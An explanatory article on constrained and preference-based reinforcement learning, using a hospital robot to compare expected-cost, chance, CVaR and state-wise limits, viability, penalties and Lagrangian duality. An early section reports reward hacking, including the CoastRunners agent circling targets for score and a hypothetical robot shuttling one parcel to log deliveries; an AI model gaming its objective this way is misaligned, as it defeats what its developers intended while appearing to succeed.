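# Constrained and preference-based reinforcement learning, and the limits of each

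## What are constrained and preference-based reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The developer usually writes the reward by hand. Constrained reinforcement learning, which is common in safety-critical control, keeps that reward and adds a limit on some other quantity, such as the time the agent spends in dangerous places. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written reward with one fitted to people's judgements. A person repeatedly compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and a program fits the reward to these choices. This method is common in robotics and in training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

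Both methods exist because few people can write a reward that captures exactly what they want. For example, a developer might reward a hospital robot for each delivery of medicines or samples between wards. But the robot must never enter the zone at the top of the stairwell, where it could fall, and it should pass people in the corridors in a way the staff like.

### The robot as a decision problem

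At each time step, the robot's *state* consists of its position, speed and load, and the positions of the people around it. The robot takes an *action*, such as turning left or stopping. The action and chance together determine the next state. The reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, here 1 when the robot hands over a delivery and 0 otherwise. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

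A *policy*, written π, gives the probability that the robot takes each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which for this robot is one shift. Developers often discount the return, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability.

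One more quantity makes the rest easier to follow. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the share of (discounted) time that it spends in each state-action pair. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as an expected discounted count of visits, which comes to

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P_t^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $P_t^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that a robot following π is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor (1 − γ) makes all the shares add up to one. If the expected return is scaled by the same factor, it becomes a weighted average of rewards:

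$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The return from a reward of this kind depends only on the share of time the robot spends on each action in each place, so two policies with the same shares earn the same return.

### Why a hand-written reward falls short

Suppose one policy stays in the corridors and completes a delivery on 10 percent of time steps, for a scaled return of 0.10. Another cuts through the stairwell zone, spends 2 percent of its time there and delivers on 12 percent of steps. If only deliveries count, the shortcut policy has the higher return. To discourage the shortcut, the developer subtracts a penalty w for every step in the zone, which changes that policy's return to 0.12 − 0.02w. With w = 2, its return is 0.08, lower than the corridor policy's 0.10.

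If parked beds later block the corridors, the corridor policy may deliver on only 5 percent of steps, and the stairwell policy scores higher again, at 0.08 against 0.05. The developer wanted to prohibit the stairwell, but the penalty only lowers the score for using it. A much larger penalty can cause a different problem. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, report that when algorithms trade reward against safety through a penalty, small penalties tend to give unsafe policies, and large ones give policies so cautious that they do the task badly.

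Politeness is harder still, because there is no obvious quantity to penalise. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), for example, uses a reward that adds up terms for progress towards the goal, speed, and yielding when a pedestrian crosses the robot's path. The speed term has to drop to zero while someone is in the yielding zone, because it would otherwise discourage the robot from stopping. Collision penalties depend on blame. The penalty is heaviest when the robot had the pedestrian in view ahead and kept advancing, and lighter when the fault is not wholly the robot's. The researchers set the weights by trial and error in preliminary training runs.

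Yielding is only part of good manners. The robot in *Look Further* (2026), a study of navigation in residential buildings, starts to make room for a person from eight metres away. The same paper discusses an earlier planner that steers a robot to the side where people expect to pass by local custom. A nurse pushing a trolley and a patient on crutches probably want different things. Staff who would immediately agree on which of two encounters was ruder could still be unable to write a formula for good manners.

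The developer therefore nearly always specifies a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for what she wants. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the specified objective while doing badly on the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, but a well-known case is older.

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, with the in-game score as its reward. They assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

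Nothing had malfunctioned. The score was a fair guide to racing while the players were people trying to win, but not once an agent optimised the score itself. Dharna and colleagues point out that the reward was only partly at fault, since the agent would probably never have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon. The hospital robot could similarly carry one parcel back and forth between two neighbouring wards, logging a delivery each time.

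### Limiting where the robot goes

Constrained reinforcement learning takes the stairwell out of the reward altogether. The developer writes a second signal, the *cost*, which is 1 for each step inside the zone and 0 everywhere else. She also sets a *budget* d, the most of that cost she will allow. The task is then

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected total cost. This is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. There can be several costs, each with its own budget, and *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents the framework as a way for developers to state directly what behaviour they will accept.

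In the running example, the scaled expected cost is the occupancy of the zone, which was 2 percent for the shortcut policy. A budget of 1 percent excludes that policy however many deliveries it makes. Blocked corridors cannot change this, although they did change the outcome when the zone only carried a penalty.

Researchers sometimes call such limits "hard constraints", which is misleading because $J_C$ is an average over many episodes, and single episodes may exceed the limit. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) uses the term for the limit in a CMDP, before its training method relaxes that limit into a penalty. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget.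 In the hospital, this would mean that the robot stays away from the top of the stairs in ninety shifts and spends a hundred time steps there in each of the other ten.

The budget of 25 in the example is the figure Wagner and colleagues give for Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. They note that most prior work sets the budget above zero, which they think is reasonable when the cost stands for wear or battery use, but wrong when any cost at all means a catastrophe.

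*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) writes the strict requirement as $h(s_t)\le 0$ for all t, where h is a function that is positive exactly in the states that break the rule. An *expected-cost constraint* limits the average cost, while a *state-wise constraint* like this one must hold at every step of every episode. Only a state-wise constraint is hard in the strict sense.

Probabilities in the theorems can mislead in the same way. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its constraint holds with high probability throughout training. Its appendix explains that this probability is over the randomness in the learning process, and that the constraint limits only the expected cost. Even when the constraint holds, it does not guarantee that any particular run of the robot will stay within that limit.

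### Scoring what the robot does

The developer can use preferences to teach the robot manners. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The agent acts, and the program stores short stretches of its behaviour, called segments. A labeller compares two segments and marks the better one. The program fits a *reward model*, a function that scores state-action pairs, to the labeller's choices. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on those scores. As the agent's behaviour changes, the labeller compares new segments and the program refits the reward model.

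A thousand segments make 499,500 pairs, too many for people to compare, so each round allows a fixed number of comparisons. Scores are usually linked to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one segment to another is a logistic function of the difference in their total scores.

In the hospital, nurses would compare pairs of clips of the robot meeting someone in a corridor, without having to define politeness. *SP3O* (2026) cites work on this approach from 2011, but adds that many methods developed before the one Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 needed restrictive assumptions, such as a discrete set of states and actions or known transition probabilities. Neither assumption holds for a robot in a busy corridor.

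Whether people or a program make the comparisons affects how much must be specified by hand. *SPLC* (2026), which trains robots to move through crowds, uses comparisons of segments because broad social norms are often hard to quantify in a hand-written reward. However, its labels come from a program that applies three written criteria, including human safety and progress towards the goal, so someone still has to define good passing in the labelling rule instead of the reward. Having people label the segments avoids the need for such a rule but takes up their time.

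The term "state-action preferences", a common shorthand for what such methods learn, is also misleading, because people rarely judge a single state-action pair, even though the reward model takes one as input. In the formula in *UBP2* (2026), the probability of a choice depends on the sum of the scores over a whole segment. Segment length varies. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which works on robot manipulation, used segments of 4 steps in one set of experiments and 64 in another.

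One choice between clips therefore covers several actions without showing which of them mattered. If a nurse prefers the clip in which the robot first slows down and then moves aside, scores of 3 and 1 for the two actions explain her choice as well as scores of 1 and 3. But the policy usually trains on the score of each step. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch makes it much harder to assign credit correctly to individual actions.

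One exception is *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which accepts comparisons of single states as well as whole trajectories, and notes that a single frame can be easier to judge than a full video. That may well be true for a video game, but single frames seem less promising for judging whether a robot passes politely, because a still frame hides the robot's speed and what it did a moment before.

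A learned preference also differs from a limit, even when it is called a constraint. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a dissertation that covers both methods, places "preference-induced constraints" beside explicit ones. But a reward model's scores add up just as hand-written rewards do, so a robot can lose points for one rude encounter and earn them back with several pleasant ones. That is tolerable for manners but unacceptable for the stairwell, so the same robot may need both methods.

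### Three questions for both methods

Developers still have to specify something with either method. Laidlaw and colleagues write that constrained reinforcement learning "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. They also count a reward learned from human data as a proxy, and note that such rewards often fail on behaviour unlike that seen in training. The stairwell rule works only if someone has drawn the zone in the right place and the robot can locate it. The reward model depends on which nurses made the choices and which clips they saw.

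So the same questions apply to both. What does the method guarantee, under what assumptions, and does the guarantee cover tonight's shift or only the average over many shifts? How many deliveries are lost, and how much training data and how many hours of human work does the method need? Does it fail because the agent finds a gap between the specification and the intention, or because the specification was wrong from the start?

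## What does a constraint on visited states promise?

The budget in a constrained Markov decision process applies to an average over many episodes, so what the hospital robot may do in a single shift depends on how its developer formulates the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations. Some restrict an expected value, one restricts a probability, and others require the limit to hold with probability one.

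A single robot example can show how the main forms of constraint differ. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each time step in the stairwell zone, and C is its total undiscounted cost over a shift of 1,000 steps. The developer sets the budget d at 25. After training, the robot stays out of the zone in 90 percent of shifts and spends 250 steps there in the other 10 percent.

### Limits on the average

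The usual constraint is a limit on expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d.$$

The robot's expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25, so it meets the budget exactly.

Markov's inequality shows how little the average implies about a single shift. For any quantity that cannot be negative,

$$P(C\ge x)\le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{x}.$$

With an average of 25 steps in the zone per shift, at most 10 percent of shifts can have 250 or more, and this robot reaches that maximum. At most half can have 50 or more. For x = 25 the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. A robot that spends 26 steps in the zone in 96 shifts out of 100, and none in the other four, has an expected cost of 24.96. It satisfies the constraint, although it exceeds 25 in nearly every shift. To ensure through the average alone that at most 1 percent of shifts have 25 or more steps in the zone, the developer would have to cut the budget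 to 0.25.

Li and colleagues point out that the average also includes different starting points. Suppose the robot starts equally often from each of ten charging bays, and always spends 250 steps in the zone when it starts from one particular bay. The costs have the same distribution as before, and the robot still meets its budget, but now anyone who knows the starting bay can predict the failure.

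A limit on the occupancy of a region Z looks more like a rule about places:

$$\sum_{s\in Z}\sum_a \mu_\pi(s,a)\le\rho.$$

However, this constraint only restates the stairwell budget as a share of time. The robot spends an average of 25 of its 1,000 steps in the zone, so it meets the constraint if ρ is 2.5 percent. Many short visits count the same as a few long ones if they take the same total time.

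A small enough budget does limit the share of shifts in which the robot enters the zone at all. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one visit cannot exceed the expected number of visits. With a budget of 0.01, the robot can enter the zone in at most 1 percent of shifts. This bound holds only if the cost is undiscounted. If γ is 0.99, a visit at step 500 counts as 0.0066, so a robot could make one such visit in every shift and stay within a discounted budget of 0.01.

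The average is also informative when failure ends the episode, because the robot can then incur the cost only once. For such tasks, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that the expected discounted cost equals a discounted probability of failure. This is the chance that the robot fails within a period that has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step. An expected-cost limit on falls down the stairs may therefore guarantee more than the same limit on time spent near them.

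### Limits on the worst shifts

A *chance constraint* restricts how often the total goes over budget:

$$P(C>d)\le\alpha.$$

The robot goes over its limit in 10 percent of shifts, so it passes if α is 10 percent and fails if α is 5 percent. The size of the excess doesn't matter, so the result would be the same whether its bad shifts cost 26 or 1,000.

In another version, the developer limits the probability of ever entering the zone, $P(s_t\in Z\text{ for some }t)\le\delta$. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this version to limit a robot's probability of collision over an episode. They note that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply this constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. The limit applies to each episode separately. If δ is 1 percent, a robot can have a 63 percent chance of entering the zone at least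 once in 100 independent shifts.

To limit the size of the bad outcomes too, a developer can use *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\nu\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]\right\}\le d.$$

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed algorithms for chance and CVaR constraints with improbable but serious events in mind. The worst 10 percent of the robot's shifts have an average cost of 250, ten times the limit. The worst 20 percent, half of which are clean, have an average cost of 125. But single episodes can exceed the CVaR because it is still an average. A robot with a cost of 125 in one shift out of 100 and 0 in the rest has a CVaR of 25 at the 5 percent level, which meets the limit.

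The name "CVaR" does not always refer to the same quantity. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a limit on the expected excess over the budget. That average includes the shifts with no excess, so the robot scores 22.5 on it instead of 250.

### Limits on every shift and every step

An *almost-sure* limit on total cost applies to every episode, apart from events of probability zero:

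$$P(C\le d)=1.$$

The robot fails, because one shift in ten goes over. A robot that spends exactly 25 steps in the zone in every shift passes.

To keep such a promise, the robot generally has to take into account the cost it has already accumulated. Jiang and colleagues note that a policy that ignores this cost may be unable to meet the limit, or may collect less reward than it could. Developers therefore often add to the state the remaining budget, which starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. Wachi and colleagues show that the total stays within d exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining at that point, so a limit on the total becomes a limit on each step. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites Sauté RL, from 2022, as a method that uses this technique to aim for almost-sure limits.

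A state-wise constraint requires $h(s_t)\le 0$ at every step, so it allows no violations. If h is positive inside the stairwell zone, the robot satisfies the constraint only if it never enters that zone. It may still drive along the edge at full speed or hit someone in a corridor, since h measures neither. Some versions tolerate a small cost at each step, which can add up to a large total. A tolerance of 0.1 per step allows a total of 100 over a 1,000-step shift.

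The forms run only roughly from weak to strict. The table applies them to three robots: the one above, one that spends 25 steps in the zone in every shift, and one that spends all 1,000 steps there in 4 percent of shifts.

| Limit | 250 in 10% of shifts | 25 in every shift | 1,000 in 4% of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | met (25) | met (25) | broken (40) |
| Over 25 in at most 5% of shifts | broken (10%) | met (0%) | met (4%) |
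| CVaR of the worst 5% at most 25 | broken (250) | met (25) | broken (800) |
| At most 25 in every shift | broken | met | broken |
| Never in the zone | broken | broken | broken |

The robot with the worst single shifts meets the chance constraint but violates the supposedly weaker limit on expected cost. However, any policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets both of these constraints for the same d and α.

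### When a state is already lost

Suppose the robot is driving straight at a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{2^2}{2\times 1}=2\text{ m}.$$

When the robot is 1 m from the wall, it has touched nothing, so it hasn't broken any rule. But even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the wall about 0.6 seconds later at 1.4 m/s.

The *viable set* contains the states from which some policy can keep the constraint satisfied forever. If the robot can only brake, a state is viable when the robot's distance from the wall is at least v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration. At 1 m/s, it needs half a metre. At 2 m/s, it needs 2 m on a dry floor and 4 m on a wet floor that halves its deceleration, so the viable set is smaller on the wet floor even though the rule and the wall are the same.

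This set has several names in the literature, including "viability kernel" in *Safe Value Functions* (2021). The paper explains that avoiding the failure states at each step is not enough, because doing so may later become impossible. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that has five states. States 1, 2 and 3 are viable, in state 4 the ship is intact but cannot avoid crashing, and state 5 is a crash.

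Li and colleagues express the same idea as a number, the worst future value of h under the best possible policy:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t).$$

The viable states are those where this value is zero or less. For the braking robot, let h be minus the distance to the wall, which is positive past the wall. The value is the stopping distance minus the distance available. It is +1 for the robot 1 m away and −1 for a robot at the same speed 3 m away, which can stop 1 m short of the wall.

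A viable state is safe only if the robot's policy uses the chance to stop. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore defines a feasible set for each policy, made up of the states from which that policy never breaks the rule. A policy that starts braking 1.5 m from the wall will crash from the 3 m state, although a better policy would not.

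Looking a few steps ahead may not be enough either. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated emergency-braking task in which a controller planned five steps ahead and checked the constraint only on those steps. By the time a collision appeared in its plan, full braking could no longer prevent it. If the hospital robot moves at 2 m/s and plans five steps of 0.1 seconds each, its plan covers only 1 m, half the distance it needs to stop.

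### State-wise limits or expected cost?

Several papers from 2026 argue that developers should replace cumulative limits with state-wise ones. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that an agent can violate the constraint at particular steps and still keep its total below the threshold. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same objection about isolated unsafe actions, and derives a limit for each action from the remaining budget and time.

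Hao and colleagues add that expected cost also makes learning harder, because it does not directly show whether the present action is taking the robot towards a state with no way out. As violations become rare, the robot also gets fewer examples from which to learn how to avoid them. In their own emergency-braking test, their feasibility-based method stayed safe from every starting state they evaluated, with an average gap of 1.05 percent to the best achievable performance. The other constrained methods had larger gaps or broke the constraint. This is a small loss of performance for safety, but braking has simple dynamics and a known optimum, unlike moving through a crowded ward.

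Much of the disagreement depends on the size of the budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that a discounted count of violations from a given state is zero exactly when the policy never breaks the rule from there. A cost that cannot be negative and averages zero must be zero with probability one. So if each violation costs 1, then for the starting states it covers, an expected-cost constraint with a budget of zero guarantees essentially the same thing as a state-wise constraint. The objection is to positive budgets, which Wagner and colleagues also reject for catastrophes but accept for wear and battery use.

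Suppose C measures tyre wear. The hospital does not care whether wear comes evenly or in bursts, because it buys tyres by the year. C has a standard deviation of 75 in a single shift, but its average over 1,000 independent shifts has a standard deviation of only 2.4 around a mean of 25. The same reasoning applies to electricity use and to minor events such as briefly blocking a door, where the operator wants a low rate and can tolerate a bad day.

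A developer has to ask what a cost stands for, as the example of energy use shows. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. Jiang and colleagues use almost the same example for a worst-case limit. Limiting average energy use is enough to control an electricity bill, but a robot that meets the average can still run out of battery on a day when it uses more.

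Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure constraints also usually lower the reward. A rule against even the lightest contact could keep the hospital robot in its charging bay whenever the ward is busy. Wachi and colleagues suggest that expected cost is popular partly because it has the same mathematical form as the return, so algorithms can combine the two easily.

Sometimes no policy can guarantee that the agent will never visit an unsafe state. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) point out in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* that if chance can eventually carry the agent from any state to any other, no algorithm can avoid unsafe states. A robot that people may bump into at any moment is probably closer to this case than a robot alone in a warehouse. One response is to weaken the definition of viability. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented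 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as viable if some policy can stay safe from there with high probability over a finite number of steps.

Developers can combine the two forms of constraint. For the hospital, a state-wise rule for the stairwell and an expected-cost limit for tyre wear seem natural. The mathematics of viability can also enforce a budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) treats the remaining budget as part of the state, estimates whether it is enough to finish safely, and excludes actions that would leave too little.

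### Safety during training and afterwards

The developer must also decide whether a limit applies to every policy the robot runs while it is learning, or only to the finished one. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for cumulative limits usually aim for safety once training has converged, while those for per-step limits typically try to ensure it during training as well.

Neither promise implies the other. Suppose the robot enters the stairwell zone in 5 percent of 10,000 training shifts. That is 500 shifts, even if the finished policy never goes near the stairs. Those entries are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable in a real hospital. Conversely, if a supervisor stops the robot every time it approaches the zone, training is safe, but the finished policy may still head for the stairs when no supervisor is present.

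Training from a fixed set of recorded data avoids the risk during learning because the robot does not act. The finished policy must still be tested, and it is easy to misjudge its average cost from a few trials. A tester who watches the example robot for ten shifts has a 35 percent chance of seeing no cost.

A guarantee about training can be weak if it limits only the expected cost, as in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The robot that spends 250 steps in the zone in one shift out of ten could behave that way throughout training without violating the guarantee.

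Mestres and colleagues prove a bound for a broader class of constraints, including limits on the probability of collision. If the first policy is safe, with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a margin that depends on errors in the robot's estimates. The permitted chances of failure add up over the updates, so to be 95 percent sure over 1,000 updates, the developer must allow each one a failure probability of only 0.00005. The number of trial runs the theorem requires for each update rises slowly as this probability shrinks, but it grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters in the policy, which may be very large for a neural network. The researchers ran their trained policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and acknowledge that the practical implementation did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

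Keeping every step safe from the first episode requires still more knowledge. Shi and colleagues assume that the algorithm is given a safe policy and the states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. They argue that without a safe policy, the robot cannot avoid unsafe states in its first episode. An untrained policy is a poor starting point because its parameters are usually random and, as Yang and colleagues explain, its feasible region starts small and grows only with training. Shi and colleagues suggest starting from an existing safe strategy, even one that earns little reward. In the hospital, this could be a slow route that staff have already tested.

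## Can a constraint be replaced by a penalty in the reward?

If the penalty for being in the stairwell zone is finite, the hospital robot will still enter whenever the extra deliveries add more reward than the penalty subtracts. In the earlier example, the shortcut gained one delivery for each step in the zone, or 3.5 when parked beds blocked the corridors. So a per-step penalty below 1 never keeps the robot out, one between 1 and 3.5 keeps it out only while the corridors are clear, and one above 3.5 keeps it out in both cases.

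The developer has to choose the penalty's weight before she knows which obstacles the robot will meet. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out that there is no straightforward relation between this weight and how much of the penalized quantity the trained policy will accumulate. They add that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem.

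The robot will also risk entering the zone when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose each step in the zone carries a penalty equal to the reward for 1,000 deliveries, and some route gains one delivery but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of putting the robot in the zone for a step. The expected penalty is half a delivery, so the robot takes the route.

### When a large enough penalty works

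If the robot must never enter the zone, a large penalty can sometimes enforce the rule exactly. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and at least one policy never enters the zone. An unconstrained problem of this kind always has a best policy that is *deterministic*, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, and each either never enters the zone or spends at least some minimum share m of its time there.

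The robot earns at most 1 per step, so a deterministic policy that enters the zone has a scaled return of at most 1 − wm. If w is greater than 1/m, this return is negative, whereas a policy that stays out has a scaled return of at least zero. The best policy under the penalised reward is then also the best policy that obeys the rule.

If m is 2 percent, a weight above 50 is enough. But if some policy strays into the zone on one step in a million, the weight must be above a million for this argument to hold. With continuous positions and speeds there may be no smallest share, so the argument gives no safe weight. Huge weights also make learning harder, because the penalty for one accidental step in the zone outweighs the reward for all of the shift's deliveries. This is probably part of why large penalties gave such timid policies in the work of Wagner and colleagues.

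The argument also depends on the budget being zero. If the budget is positive, such as an allowance for tyre wear, the developer wants the robot to use some of it and then stop, and a penalty may be unable to make the robot stop at the right point.

### A two-state example

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a small problem in which no penalty can replace the constraint. The agent starts on the left with probability 0.75 and on the right with probability 0.25. On the left it can stay, which earns 0, or cross to the right, which earns 1. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts.

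Szepesvári writes the constraint as a second reward, which is −1 for crossing, +1 for staying on the right and 0 for staying on the left. The average of this reward must be at least zero. Since the agent starts on the right in a quarter of episodes, it may cross in at most a quarter of episodes. In the hospital, the crossing could be a busy passage that the staff want the robot to use only occasionally.

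Let p be the probability that the agent stays when it starts on the left. Then

$$J_R=0.75(1-p)+0.25,\qquad J_C=0.75(1-p)\le 0.25.$$

The constraint holds when p is at least 2/3. The reward falls as p rises, so the best choice is p = 2/3, which earns 0.5. Of the two deterministic policies, always crossing earns 1 but violates the constraint, and never crossing satisfies it but earns 0.25, half of what the randomised policy earns.

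If a penalty of λ per crossing replaces the constraint, each crossing earns a net reward of 1 − λ, so the agent's choice depends only on whether λ is above or below 1.

| Set-up | Best policy | Episodes with a crossing | Reward before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 1 | always cross | 75% | 1 |
| Penalty above 1 | never cross | 0% | 0.25 |
| Penalty of exactly 1 | any policy | 0% to 75% | 0.25 to 1 |
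| Budget of 25% | stay with probability 2/3 | 25% | 0.5 |

At a penalty of exactly 1, every policy is equally good under the penalised reward, so maximising that reward does not favour the policy with p = 2/3 over any other.

The best policy also depends on where the agent tends to start. If it starts on the left with probability β, and β is above one half, the best probability of staying is p = (2β − 1)/β. For β = 0.6, the agent should stay with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3, although nothing about the left state has changed. By contrast, an unconstrained problem always has a policy that is best from every starting point.

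Szepesvári notes that a finite problem with n constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. With one budget, the hospital robot would have to randomise in only one state, so in a large building the loss from refusing to randomise may often be small, though the example shows that it is not always small. Developers have reasons to refuse, and Szepesvári mentions accountability and the difficulty of explaining a vehicle's random decision.

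However, requiring a deterministic policy makes the search much harder. Szepesvári presents a proof, which he credits to Eugene Feinberg, that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof turns a map into a decision problem in which places are states and roads are actions. Two limits on the discounted number of departures from the starting place force the agent to return after exactly as many steps as there are places. A deterministic policy can do this only by visiting every place once, and no fast algorithm is known for finding such a tour.

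### The linear program behind the constraint

If the developer allows randomised policies, she can solve the constrained problem directly by choosing the occupancy measure, written x(s,a) here, instead of the policy. Let μ₀(s) be the probability of starting in s. With the budget scaled like the return, the problem is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)C(s,a)\le d$$

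and, for every state s,

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

In the last line, the share of time spent in a state must equal the share that comes from starting there plus the share that flows in from other states. The objective and all the constraints are linear in x, so this is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem with well-tested solvers. We then compute the policy as π(a|s) = x(s,a)/Σₐ x(s,a) in every state that the agent visits.

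In Szepesvári's example, the balance conditions require the two shares on the left to add up to 0.75 and the share on the right to be 0.25. The budget limits the crossing share to 0.25, which leaves 0.5 for staying on the left. Dividing 0.5 by 0.75 gives a probability of 2/3 for staying when on the left.

The program also shows why penalties fail. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies. For any single reward, at least one corner is optimal. A budget cuts through the solid and can create a new corner partway along an edge, where the policy mixes two deterministic ones. A penalty changes the reward but leaves the solid as it was. It therefore cannot make a point in the middle of an edge the only optimum, because that point is optimal only when the whole edge is.

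The linear program requires the transition probabilities and has one variable for every state-action pair. For a robot with five actions and 10,000 combinations of position and speed, that is 50,000 variables. Including the positions of people in the corridors would add more.

### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Most theory of constrained reinforcement learning works with the *Lagrangian*, which adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*:

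$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d).$$

A policy that meets the budget has a cost no greater than d, so the added term never lowers its score. For any λ ≥ 0, the highest value of the Lagrangian is therefore at least the best return within the budget. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound. In the two-state example, the bound is 1 for λ = 0, 0.75 for λ = 0.5, 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.75 again for λ = 2. The lowest bound, 0.5, equals the best feasible policy's return.

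Paternain and colleagues prove that this agreement, called a *zero duality gap*, holds generally for expected-cost constraints. They assume that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not usually average their returns. However, some policy has the average of their occupancy measures, and its return is the average of theirs. The best return under a budget halfway between two others is therefore at least the average of the best returns under those two budgets, and a standard theorem then implies that the duality gap is zero.

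A budget of zero violates Slater's condition if the cost is never negative, since no policy can have a cost below zero. The theorem therefore does not cover a strict ban on the stairwell, although for finite problems linear programming theory still gives a zero duality gap. Neural networks add only a small error if they can represent policies closely enough. If the total error in a network's action probabilities is at most 0.001 in every state and γ is 0.99, the total error in the occupancy measure is at most 0.1.

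Uncertainty about the environment is more damaging. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where a developer knows only a range for the transition probabilities and wants the constraint to hold in the worst case. Ma and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which the duality gap is strictly positive. The averaging argument fails because the proportions in which a policy mixes two others can change with the transition probabilities, for example when a dry floor becomes wet. They add that algorithms based on multipliers may still converge when the gap is positive.

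Even a zero duality gap guarantees only that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. It doesn't guarantee that training with a penalty will find an optimal policy. Paternain and colleagues (2019) claimed that algorithms which adjust the policy and the multiplier together converge to the optimal solution. The same four researchers qualified this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), showing that such methods do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy. Every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too, and they may break the constraint or leave part of the budget unused. If only one policy maximises it, a fixed penalty weight is enough.

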